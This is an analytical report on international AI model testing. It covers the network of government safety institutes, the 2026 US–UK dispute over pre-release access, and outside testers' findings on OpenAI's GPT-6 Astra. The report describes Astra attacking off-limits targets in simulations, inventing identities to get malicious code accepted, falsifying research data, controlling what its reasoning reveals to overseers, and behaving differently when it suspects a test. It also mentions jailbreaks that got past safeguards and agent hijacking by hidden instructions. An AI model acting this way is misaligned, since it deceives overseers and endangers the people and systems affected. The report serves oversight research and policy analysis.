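- how to test a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it

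Aid donors faced the question about templates when they designed the 8+3 form, and they made the form so flexible that it saved little work. The question about secrecy matters more for coordination, because institutes cannot divide up the tests unless they are willing to share the results with one another.

The American government emphasised its own part in the agreement. NIST, the American standards agency, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and said it reflected many of the American institute's existing efforts. NIST had also drafted its own guide to benchmark testing, and the Network based its next document on it.

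The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is meant for outside evaluators, especially new ones, that want to run existing benchmarks and have software mark the answers. It leaves agents largely to other guides, and it does not cover tests of safeguards, assessments that need experts, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, or the interpretation of results. Much of what institutes do before a model's release falls into those categories.

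### One recommendation worked through

One of the members' most useful recommendations addresses a mistake they describe as among the most common and serious in this kind of testing. Evaluators often try several wordings of a question, because a poor wording can hide what a model can do. If they report the score of the best wording, part of that score is luck. The members therefore recommend dividing the test questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% for comparing wordings and other settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, to be used only once.

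In an invented example, a chemistry benchmark has 204 questions. The evaluator uses 4 to explore, 150 to compare wordings and 50 for the final score. It tries ten wordings, and the model's true success rate is 60% with each. On 150 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150), or 4 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, at roughly 66%. Reporting this figure would overstate the model's ability. The 50 questions not used to choose the wording give a score that is right on average.

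However, a final score based on only 50 questions is imprecise. Its standard deviation is about 7 points, so it could easily fall anywhere between 46% and 74%. With Cybench's 40 puzzles, the same rule would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and note that the number of questions in a group usually matters more than its share. They also advise evaluators to report the uncertainty, which in this example is larger than the error the method removes.

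Other recommendations would make it easier to reuse someone else's test. Evaluators should keep full records of the prompts and the model's answers, and note the model version, the settings and the company whose computers ran the model. The company matters because the same model can perform quite differently on different companies' systems. A second institute with these records could check a result without repeating the whole test.

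UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since offered answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons or details of how to get past safeguards. France's institute suggested starting with a quick test and going further only if the result could change somebody's decision. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI products. The Network has announced no common position on these views. Its next guidance is due to focus on agents.

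### Shared methods, separate testing

The Network's members have coordinated some of their methods. They translated a large set of prompts and made it public, so other evaluators do not have to repeat the work. They have also used the same software and marking guides, and jointly found where automated judges fail. An evaluator in a country with no institute can use all of this free of charge.

Nothing comparable exists for the testing itself. Neither the mission statement nor the 2026 documents make any member responsible for a particular danger or a particular company's models. No public list shows which institute has tested which version of a model. Members may exchange results in private, and Britain's institute does brief allied governments, but no member has a right to another's findings. When the United States and Britain fell out over early access to models in 2026, the Network's documents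 contained no procedure for settling the dispute.

Members have an obvious reason to begin with methods, because an institute can explain how it marks answers without giving away secrets or authority. It may need the developer's consent and the approval of its own security officials to share the results of a pre-release test. If it leaves a test to another country, it has to trust that country with the safety of people at home.

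The Network, like the aid clusters before it, has announced no way to check whether members follow its guidance.

### Unequal members

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each member did in the three joint tests. Singapore and Britain led part of every test and ran models in all three. The United States and Japan each led part of one test and ran models in it. Australia ran models in two tests, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in one. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

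Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools for them, and helped analyse the cyber results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya could run the tests again on its own, so it may still depend on others to find out whether later models are safer.

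Money does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and had much the same role as Kenya. Both may have preferred to concentrate on languages. An institute with few staff might reasonably decide that writing a good fraud task is a better use of its staff's time than running software that Singapore already runs well. The reports do not show whether either country had a choice, and they may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work.

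There is still a practical reason to spread the work more widely. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no institute from a country where people mainly speak those languages led the judging. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. But Kenyan staff, who were among the best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test.

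Joint tests therefore serve two purposes that can conflict. Having the most experienced institute run everything is the quickest and cheapest way to get a result. But for several institutes to be able to check one another, the less experienced ones need to run tests themselves, even if they are slower at first.

### China and others outside

The Network has ten members and leaves out most of the world, including India and China. India's absence clearly weakens the joint tests, which have covered Hindi and Telugu. In the second exercise, a single native speaker marked all the Telugu answers for Canada.

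China's absence matters more, because its companies build some of the leading models. The mission statement gives no reason for leaving China out and no rules for admitting new members. The American government has come closest to giving a reason. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It did not name China, but a Chinese application would fit badly with that aim.

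There are good arguments for admitting China. Chinese companies' open-weight models are available abroad, so a weakness that a Chinese tester finds may matter just as much in Nairobi or Paris. If Chinese institutes used the same methods as the Network, other countries could compare their results. No institute from China took part in the joint tests in Chinese. Australia tested the models in Mandarin, and Canada judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. China can already use the Network's guidance and much of its test material, because they are published, so excluding China mainly prevents the members from learning what Chinese testers know.

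The arguments against including China are mainly about trust. To measure a dangerous ability well, testers have to learn techniques for bringing it out, and these could help a rival's military or intelligence services. Members would probably be less open about the weaknesses of American models with Chinese officials present. Agreement would also be harder to reach, since even ten friendly governments left five questions open. It is also unclear whom China would send, because its national association for AI safety is a group of several institutes.

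These objections are strong for unpublished test results and for methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. They are much weaker for translation, statistics and the reporting of results, which account for most of what the Network has published. China could take part in that work without seeing anything secret. So could India, whose membership would raise fewer security concerns and help with two of the three languages in which the automated judges did worst.

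## Which government tests first: the United States and Britain, 2024 to 2026

The Network's joint tests used models that anyone could download. In late 2024, its American and British members also tested two closed models before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes published a joint report on Sonnet in November and one on o1 in December.

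The American and British institutes mostly ran separate tests designed to complement each other. Both tested hacking, for example, but with different challenges. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best other model in the comparison solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level it called "apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. Either institute's results alone would have given a one-sided picture of how o1 compared with other models. The institutes agreed that known jailbreaks usually got past Claude's safeguards, which made that finding harder to dismiss.

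The American institute got its access through agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to make their major new models available to NIST before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every leading developer. The Commerce Department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

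### The American rules of 2026

By then the White House was taking over the decision about who sees a new model first. In April Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials began drafting an executive order on how the government should review such models. One draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Just Security recounts that President Trump pulled the order hours before a signing ceremony in May because of concerns that it could slow American firms competing with China. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

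Under the final text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), security agencies design classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

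The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not mention allied governments, so a British tester is at best one of the partners and gets the model only when the 30 days end. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the American government.

| American body | Part in the 2026 arrangements |
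|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered; helps to design the tests and the framework |
| Treasury | Helps to design the tests and the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps to design the tests and the framework; directs the defence of civilian government networks |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the threshold and the framework; made the September request about Britain |
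| White House science office | Advises on the threshold and the framework |
| Commerce Department | Advises through NIST; its AI institute tests models; its export office can restrict foreign access |

Britain's usual partner, the American institute, therefore has little say over access. The order never names the institute and consults NIST only through the Commerce Secretary, whereas BGR notes that the May draft went directly to NIST's director. The institute was also in a weak position that year. Its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reported that in June the White House, citing national security, told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Testing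 continued, but the results now stayed inside the American government.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which makes them narrower than the British institute's work, which also covers chemistry and biology. The government did not publish the framework, and only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the arrangement could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. Outsiders cannot check the criteria or the length of the review without the text.

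### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order states that it does not authorise a licensing system, in which a company cannot release a product until an official approves it. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, although none did so alone. Conner had already set out this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration.

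The government took its most forceful step on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department's export office told Anthropic it needed a licence to share Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and shut both models down for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in time. Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to write code that exploited software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations notes another explanation for the requirement, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The department exempted a list of organisations and withdrew the requirement almost 20 days after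 imposing it.

OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* says OpenAI had consulted the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the organisations they chose for early access; the White House called this arrangement voluntary too.

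Supporters describe the order more modestly. The America First Policy Institute argues that developers were already giving trusted defenders early access, and that the order standardises this practice and keeps the government informed. Just Security makes almost the opposite complaint to Conner's. It argues that the order lays the groundwork for a useful mandatory review, but that the administration weakened the order by leaving the review voluntary.

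Conner's argument about how developers will behave is stronger. A company that has watched a competitor lose two products in an afternoon will think hard before refusing a request. But "licensing" may make the system sound more orderly than it is. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know what they must prove and can usually appeal. Conner wants Congress to add such safeguards, including court review.

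The label matters less to Britain than whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, one of the open questions in Conner's Lawfare article. The June letter would have covered most of the British institute's staff, because they are foreign nationals under American law. Nobody outside the process can tell whether officials based the September request about Britain on a written rule or improvised it.

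### September and October 2026

The first public sign of trouble came on 9 September, when two reports said that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*; Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic announced that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

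On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

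A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's record of early access to Anthropic's models. Perhaps earlier American reviews had ended soon enough for Britain to test as well, or officials had not enforced the policy before.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Summarising that report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Narayan, the British minister for AI. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), reported more cautiously that developers could now share models with Britain without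 getting into trouble with the administration. The reversal did not require them to share models.

Accounts also differ on what the White House had done. Politico reported that it had asked companies to stop sharing, while Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" them to stop. No official document has settled the matter, and when the companies first heard from the White House is not public.

### The case for American agencies going first

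The administration's stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. A model that is very good at hacking can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, so defenders who get it first can repair those flaws before attackers find them. The June order set up the clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

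Secrecy is another reason for caution, because every organisation that receives an unreleased model is one more place where a spy could learn about it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But Irving was talking about the companies' security, and nobody has publicly accused the British institute of leaking a model.

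These arguments justify early American access better than exclusive access. British testers could work alongside the American agencies without delaying them, and Britain is an ally that already receives sensitive American intelligence. Testing in sequence also harms Britain more than the length of the American review suggests, because British results may arrive after the public release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans to give a model to partners on day 30 and to the public on day 40, and that the British institute needs 20 days. The institute would finish about 20 days before the public release if it started with the Americans on day 1, but ten days after the release if it started on day 30. The developer could postpone the launch, but would rather not because it has competitors.

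### The case for an ally's own tests

Britain wants early warning for the same reason as the United States. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that a new model can exploit in Ohio is probably present in Leeds. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the institute to the factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833. Narayan said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. The comparison supports having expert staff, but the inspectors could enter a mill uninvited, and the institute has no equivalent power.

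Independent checking is the stronger argument, because the United States gains from it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of weaknesses through its pre-release tests, and the institute has no stake in whether an American product succeeds. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a recent example of the benefit. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good test score is less reassuring, and a developer has less reason than an independent tester to look into it.

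An American review cannot fully replace this work, even if the American testers are excellent. The August framework concentrates on hacking, and the American institute no longer publishes its evaluations. A British minister relying on the American result might not know which dangers the tests covered, let alone how hard the testers had tried.

### What Britain missed

The institute's clearest loss is Mythos 5.1, which it did not test before release. Because Anthropic limited the model to American organisations, the institute could not buy access afterwards. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats Opus 5.5 as a second model that Anthropic did not submit. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the evidence shows only that OpenAI received the request and launched the models shortly before the request became public. OpenAI has not said whether it had already shown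 them to the institute.

Testers who first get a model after it goes on general sale can still ask it questions and attack its safeguards. But it is too late to warn the developer before launch, and they may not get a version with fewer safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model can do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the dispute was public. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 32 days, from 9 September to 11 October, and longer if Anthropic took more time to hand over the model. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest models again, but the British government has not published a list of the tests cancelled, postponed or later made up.

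Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much harm the dispute did. The institute might have found a serious flaw in one of these models, or it might have repeated what American testers already knew. Finding out would require the British test plans and the American results, and both are secret. The four models also came out within about two weeks of one another, so even with full access the institute might not have had enough staff to examine each one thoroughly.

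### Why an agreement between institutes is fragile

The British institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer is willing and the American government does not object. Few people noticed the second condition before September because Washington had seldom used its influence this way. Anthropic had worked with the institute for years, and its chief executive was publicly calling for stronger oversight of AI that month, but the company apparently gave more weight to a request from the White House.

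A hostile government can undo a division of labour among aid agencies in much the same way, by keeping the responsible agency out of a district. With AI models, the developer's home government has that power, and it can also belong to the group that agreed on the division, as the United States belongs to the Network.

If the institutes had agreed that Britain would test all new models for dangerous biology and the United States would test them for hacking, they would have avoided some duplication. But in September, nobody else would have been preparing to run the biology tests on Mythos 5.1. The institutes could have kept all their promises to one another and still left that danger unexamined. The more they specialise, the larger the gap in testing a single refusal leaves, unless another institute can take over at short notice.

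Compulsory access would solve only part of this. If Parliament gave ministers the power to demand models, a developer could no longer refuse just because it was reluctant. It might still face a British order to hand over a model and an American order to withhold it, and an American company would have good reason to fear its own government more. Britain could try to depend less on American models. An article in Lawfare argues that sudden restrictions encourage other countries to do this, often by turning to Chinese open-weight models. But the institute would still have to test American models for as long as British people used them.

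Britain and Canada renewed their agreement on 13 October, two days after the reversal. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) builds on a partnership from May 2024 and recommits the two countries' institutes to working together. They will regularly exchange information on models' abilities, new risks and testing methods, and will work on standards that both countries can recognise. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The governments will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so neither has promised to run a test for the other.

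The agreement could still reduce the damage from another interruption. If Canada's institute had already tested a model, British officials could use its findings, provided the developer's terms allowed Canada to share them. But the September request was based on the companies being American, and that reasoning would apply equally to Canadian testers. If a developer withheld a model from both countries, neither would have findings to share.

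## One AI model, many outside testers

When a developer keeps a model from a government institute, a private evaluator may still be able to test it. The American nonprofit METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1. The model's absence from British testing caused concern in Whitehall, as Ticong (2026) noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In the same week of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which both the British institute and several private evaluators had tested.

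Astra is a good case for asking what extra testers add. OpenAI considers it the most capable model it has released widely, and the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The main source is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and how it was tested. OpenAI decides what goes in the card, so it may leave out some outside tests.

### Who tested Astra

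OpenAI names five outside testers: the British institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular and SecureBio. It also mentions four unnamed private red-teaming organisations, some of which could be firms already on the list.

For comparison, the table includes METR's test of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) published a summary on 1 September, and Anthropic cited the findings in its card for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in several rows, is the earlier OpenAI model that most testers used as a baseline.

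| Tester | Danger tested | Access | Time | Main result | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute (government) | Acting outside permitted limits; sabotaging research | Included the model's raw reasoning | Not stated | Attacked forbidden or doubtful targets in some simulations; no sabotage | OpenAI's card |
| British institute (government) | Whether overseers can follow the model's reasoning | Included the model's raw reasoning | "Limited" | Could control what its reasoning revealed in 93% of samples (Sol: 48%) | OpenAI's card |
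| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version with visible reasoning | Three days | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task | OpenAI's card |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | Four versions, one without biological safeguards | Not stated | Highest virology score SecureBio had seen | OpenAI's card |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Sealed test environment | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 challenges (Sol: 34) | OpenAI's card and Irregular's own article |
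| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Version with safeguards on | Not stated | 8.5% of attacks worked within 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) | OpenAI's card |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | Could see which safeguard had blocked a request | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI's card |
| METR, on Mythos 5.1 | Automating AI research | Visible reasoning, plus information from Anthropic | Ten working days | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low | METR's website and Anthropic's card |

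Irregular's article, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same headline result as OpenAI's card. For most of the other tests, readers rely on the few paragraphs that OpenAI published.

### What several bodies tested and what nobody did

| Danger | Outside testers of Astra | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, sabotage and acting outside limits | British institute, Apollo | Several |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Four unnamed firms; SecureBio for biology | Several |
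| Hacking ability | Irregular | One |
| Biological ability | SecureBio | One |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | Gray Swan | One |
| Reasoning that overseers cannot follow | British institute | One, in part |
| Chemical ability | – | None |
| Automating AI research | – | None |
| Harm to children and to users in distress | – | None |

Only OpenAI tested for dangers involving AI research and vulnerable users. Chemical weapons had less coverage. OpenAI gave priority to biological threats, which it considers more severe, and used the biological results to set the risk level for both.

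The gap in AI research is the most surprising, because METR specialises in it and was testing Anthropic's models for it at about the same time. OpenAI ran five tests of its own. In one, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. It scored 78%. OpenAI judged this still below its threshold for high risk, though an outside evaluator might have set a different threshold.

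OpenAI lists no American government tester. American agencies may well have examined Astra under the June order, but they do not publish such results. If they did examine it, the table understates how much outside testing Astra received, particularly for hacking.

### Duplication or replication

The clearest duplication was in virology, where OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on SecureBio's questions. In OpenAI's run, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as failures and 63.1% with refusals counted as successes, which implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio left refused questions out. By that method, OpenAI's score would be 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or about 60%, close to SecureBio's 57.8%. The second run gives some assurance that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it could not show whether the questions measure a real danger, because both teams used the same ones.

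The British institute learned more by using a different method. OpenAI had given Astra extremely hard hacking puzzles and put an easier prize in a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of cases at its highest effort, and Astra never did. The institute instead simulated a hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it. In some runs it invented identities and made helpful contributions to a software project so that the maintainers would later accept its malicious code.

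It is unclear how worrying this is, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. A model that attacks only targets it has identified as fake is less dangerous than one that attacks real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI had described its own result of zero as limited evidence, and six days after the release it added further warnings against overinterpreting its alignment tests.

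Outside testers can also miss what a developer finds. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (software with all its usual defences in place). OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work without advice. Astra broke into a test version of a hardened browser after 29 hours and into the official release after a further 12. It also found a working attack on an operating system within 12 hours. The targets may have differed, or OpenAI may have used a larger computing budget than Irregular, whose budget it does not report. A reader who saw only Irregular's result might reasonably have placed Astra below the Critical level.

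OpenAI and SecureBio both found that Astra's biological safeguards were better than Sol's at stopping dangerous requests and slightly worse at allowing harmless ones. OpenAI rated 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe requests as safe, and 97.0% of its responses to requests with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio found that Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. These figures do not contradict each other, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal and each team chose its own requests. A government deciding whether to trust the safeguards would still want to read the 17% or so of SecureBio's requests that Astra should have refused but did not.

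Sometimes testers' results may differ only because of sample size. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, whereas the British institute saw no sabotage in its own research simulation. At Apollo's rate, a team doing 500 runs would see no falsification 43% of the time, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Most of this overlap was therefore useful. OpenAI does not say in what order the teams worked, so readers cannot tell which team would have changed a decision by finding a problem first.

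### How much another tester adds

If each of *n* independent testers catches a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.6 and three testers, this chance is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

Now suppose the testers share a method, and half the time this makes them all succeed or all fail together. In those cases three testers are no better than one, and catch the flaw with probability 0.6. The overall chance of catching it falls to 0.5 × 0.936 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.768.

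| Number of testers | Fully independent | Shared method half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.79995 |

The right-hand column never passes 0.8, no matter how many testers join. Two independent testers do better than ten who share a method half the time. In general, if the testers succeed or fail together a fraction *s* of the time, the ceiling is 1 − *s*(1 − *p*).

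The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find and ignores false alarms, which become more likely as testers are added. If each tester has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that is not there, three independent testers have a 27% chance of producing at least one false report. More importantly, *p* is zero for a danger that nobody examines, and none of the nine outside testers examined Astra's ability to automate AI research.

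Outside testers may all fail in the same way, and one likely cause is a model that recognises when it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given how often the model showed this awareness and how little time there was for testing, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

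Anthropic has the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which analyses tests of Mythos 5.2, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages come from readings of the model's internal activity, so they are not comparable with Apollo's. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, adding testers whose tests are equally artificial will not help much.

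### Shared tools such as Inspect

Inspect, the British institute's free software, handles the routine parts of a test. It sends questions to a model, lets the model use tools, records what happens and passes the result to a scorer. Two evaluators can use it while writing their own questions and scoring the answers differently, so most of their mistakes would still be independent.

The institute used an internal version of Inspect Petri for its simulated hacking exercise. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has AI models play the people and systems that the tested model deals with. In the institute's test, other models simulated every tool that Astra tried to use. Evaluators who share such a tool also share its simulated environment, so a model that can spot the simulation in one evaluator's test can probably spot it in another's. Anthropic has also used Petri to compare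 its Mythos Preview model with others.

Testers can share some tools without lowering their combined chance of catching a flaw, if they use the time saved to test better. Three independent testers who each have a 0.6 chance of catching the flaw have a combined chance of 0.936. If a common tool makes them succeed or fail together 10% of the time, that falls to 0.902. But the tool also saves each team weeks of programming. If they use that time to raise their individual chance to 0.7, the combined chance rises to 0.946, slightly higher than without the tool. If they share so much that they succeed or fail together half the time, the combined chance is only 0.837, even with the same individual improvement.

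These numbers are invented, but they support sharing the routine software and keeping the scenarios, simulators and markers varied. As a safeguard, one team could repeat a sample of its tests in different software, which would take little extra work.

Shared benchmarks carry a similar risk. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Anthropic had used the same benchmark for Claude Opus 5. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. Any evaluator who ran ExploitBench on Astra would probably have got the same inflated score. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

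Sharing also lets one user repair a fault for everybody, an advantage the formula leaves out. OpenAI found that the public marking software for another hacking benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI improved the marking and offered the fix to the benchmark's maintainer.

### Short tests and changing versions

Evaluators complain most often about lack of time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of them. The British institute could not finish testing how well overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, the setting where monitoring matters most. The institute had also planned to rely on summaries of the model's reasoning in its own hacking tests, but found that these were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long hacking tasks.

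METR had longer, but ten working days is still short for tasks that can take a model many hours, and METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability, and METR would have had to develop more. Extra days of access would not have solved this, because METR needs time to write and check hard tasks before the model arrives.

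Developers also keep changing the model during the test period. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra, and METR observed an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 in September, about seven weeks before publication. A developer can fix or introduce problems in that interval.

Outside testers do not always see the final version of a model, which is the one the public uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That is a little harsh, since outsiders had done some of the checking, but OpenAI had engaged them and reported their results itself.

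### What outside tests cost developers

Developers say less about their own burden. OpenAI does not report how many staff hours it spent on outside testers, but its card describes some of the work. OpenAI gave SecureBio four versions of Astra, one without the usual biological safeguards, and gave the four red-teaming firms a special connection that showed which layer of protection had stopped each attack. Its staff then had to reproduce the firms' findings, rate them, fix any weaknesses and record the repairs.

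For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities and let METR interview a staff member. Much of this could be reused. Once Anthropic has compiled the scores for one evaluator, it can send them to a second with little extra work, unless a contract forbids it.

But reuse makes evaluators less independent of the developer and of one another. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's information and on knowledge of earlier models, with its own tests as a supplement. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the developer supplied much of the material. METR's verdict on Mythos 5.2 also rested largely on Anthropic's information, along with a strong result on one task. METR (2026) discloses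 this, which at least lets readers discount the agreement.

An evaluator cannot avoid relying on the developer for some data. A ten-day test cannot show how much faster a company's researchers work with a new model, and the company may be the only one that knows. It is better to ask for the underlying records and check a sample of them than to refuse the data.

Some of the work of testing would remain even without outside testers. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. These internal attackers had access to Astra's reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed. They found new ways to get help with writing attack software, and OpenAI then blocked those methods. The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but they had less information and may have started after OpenAI made these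 fixes.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

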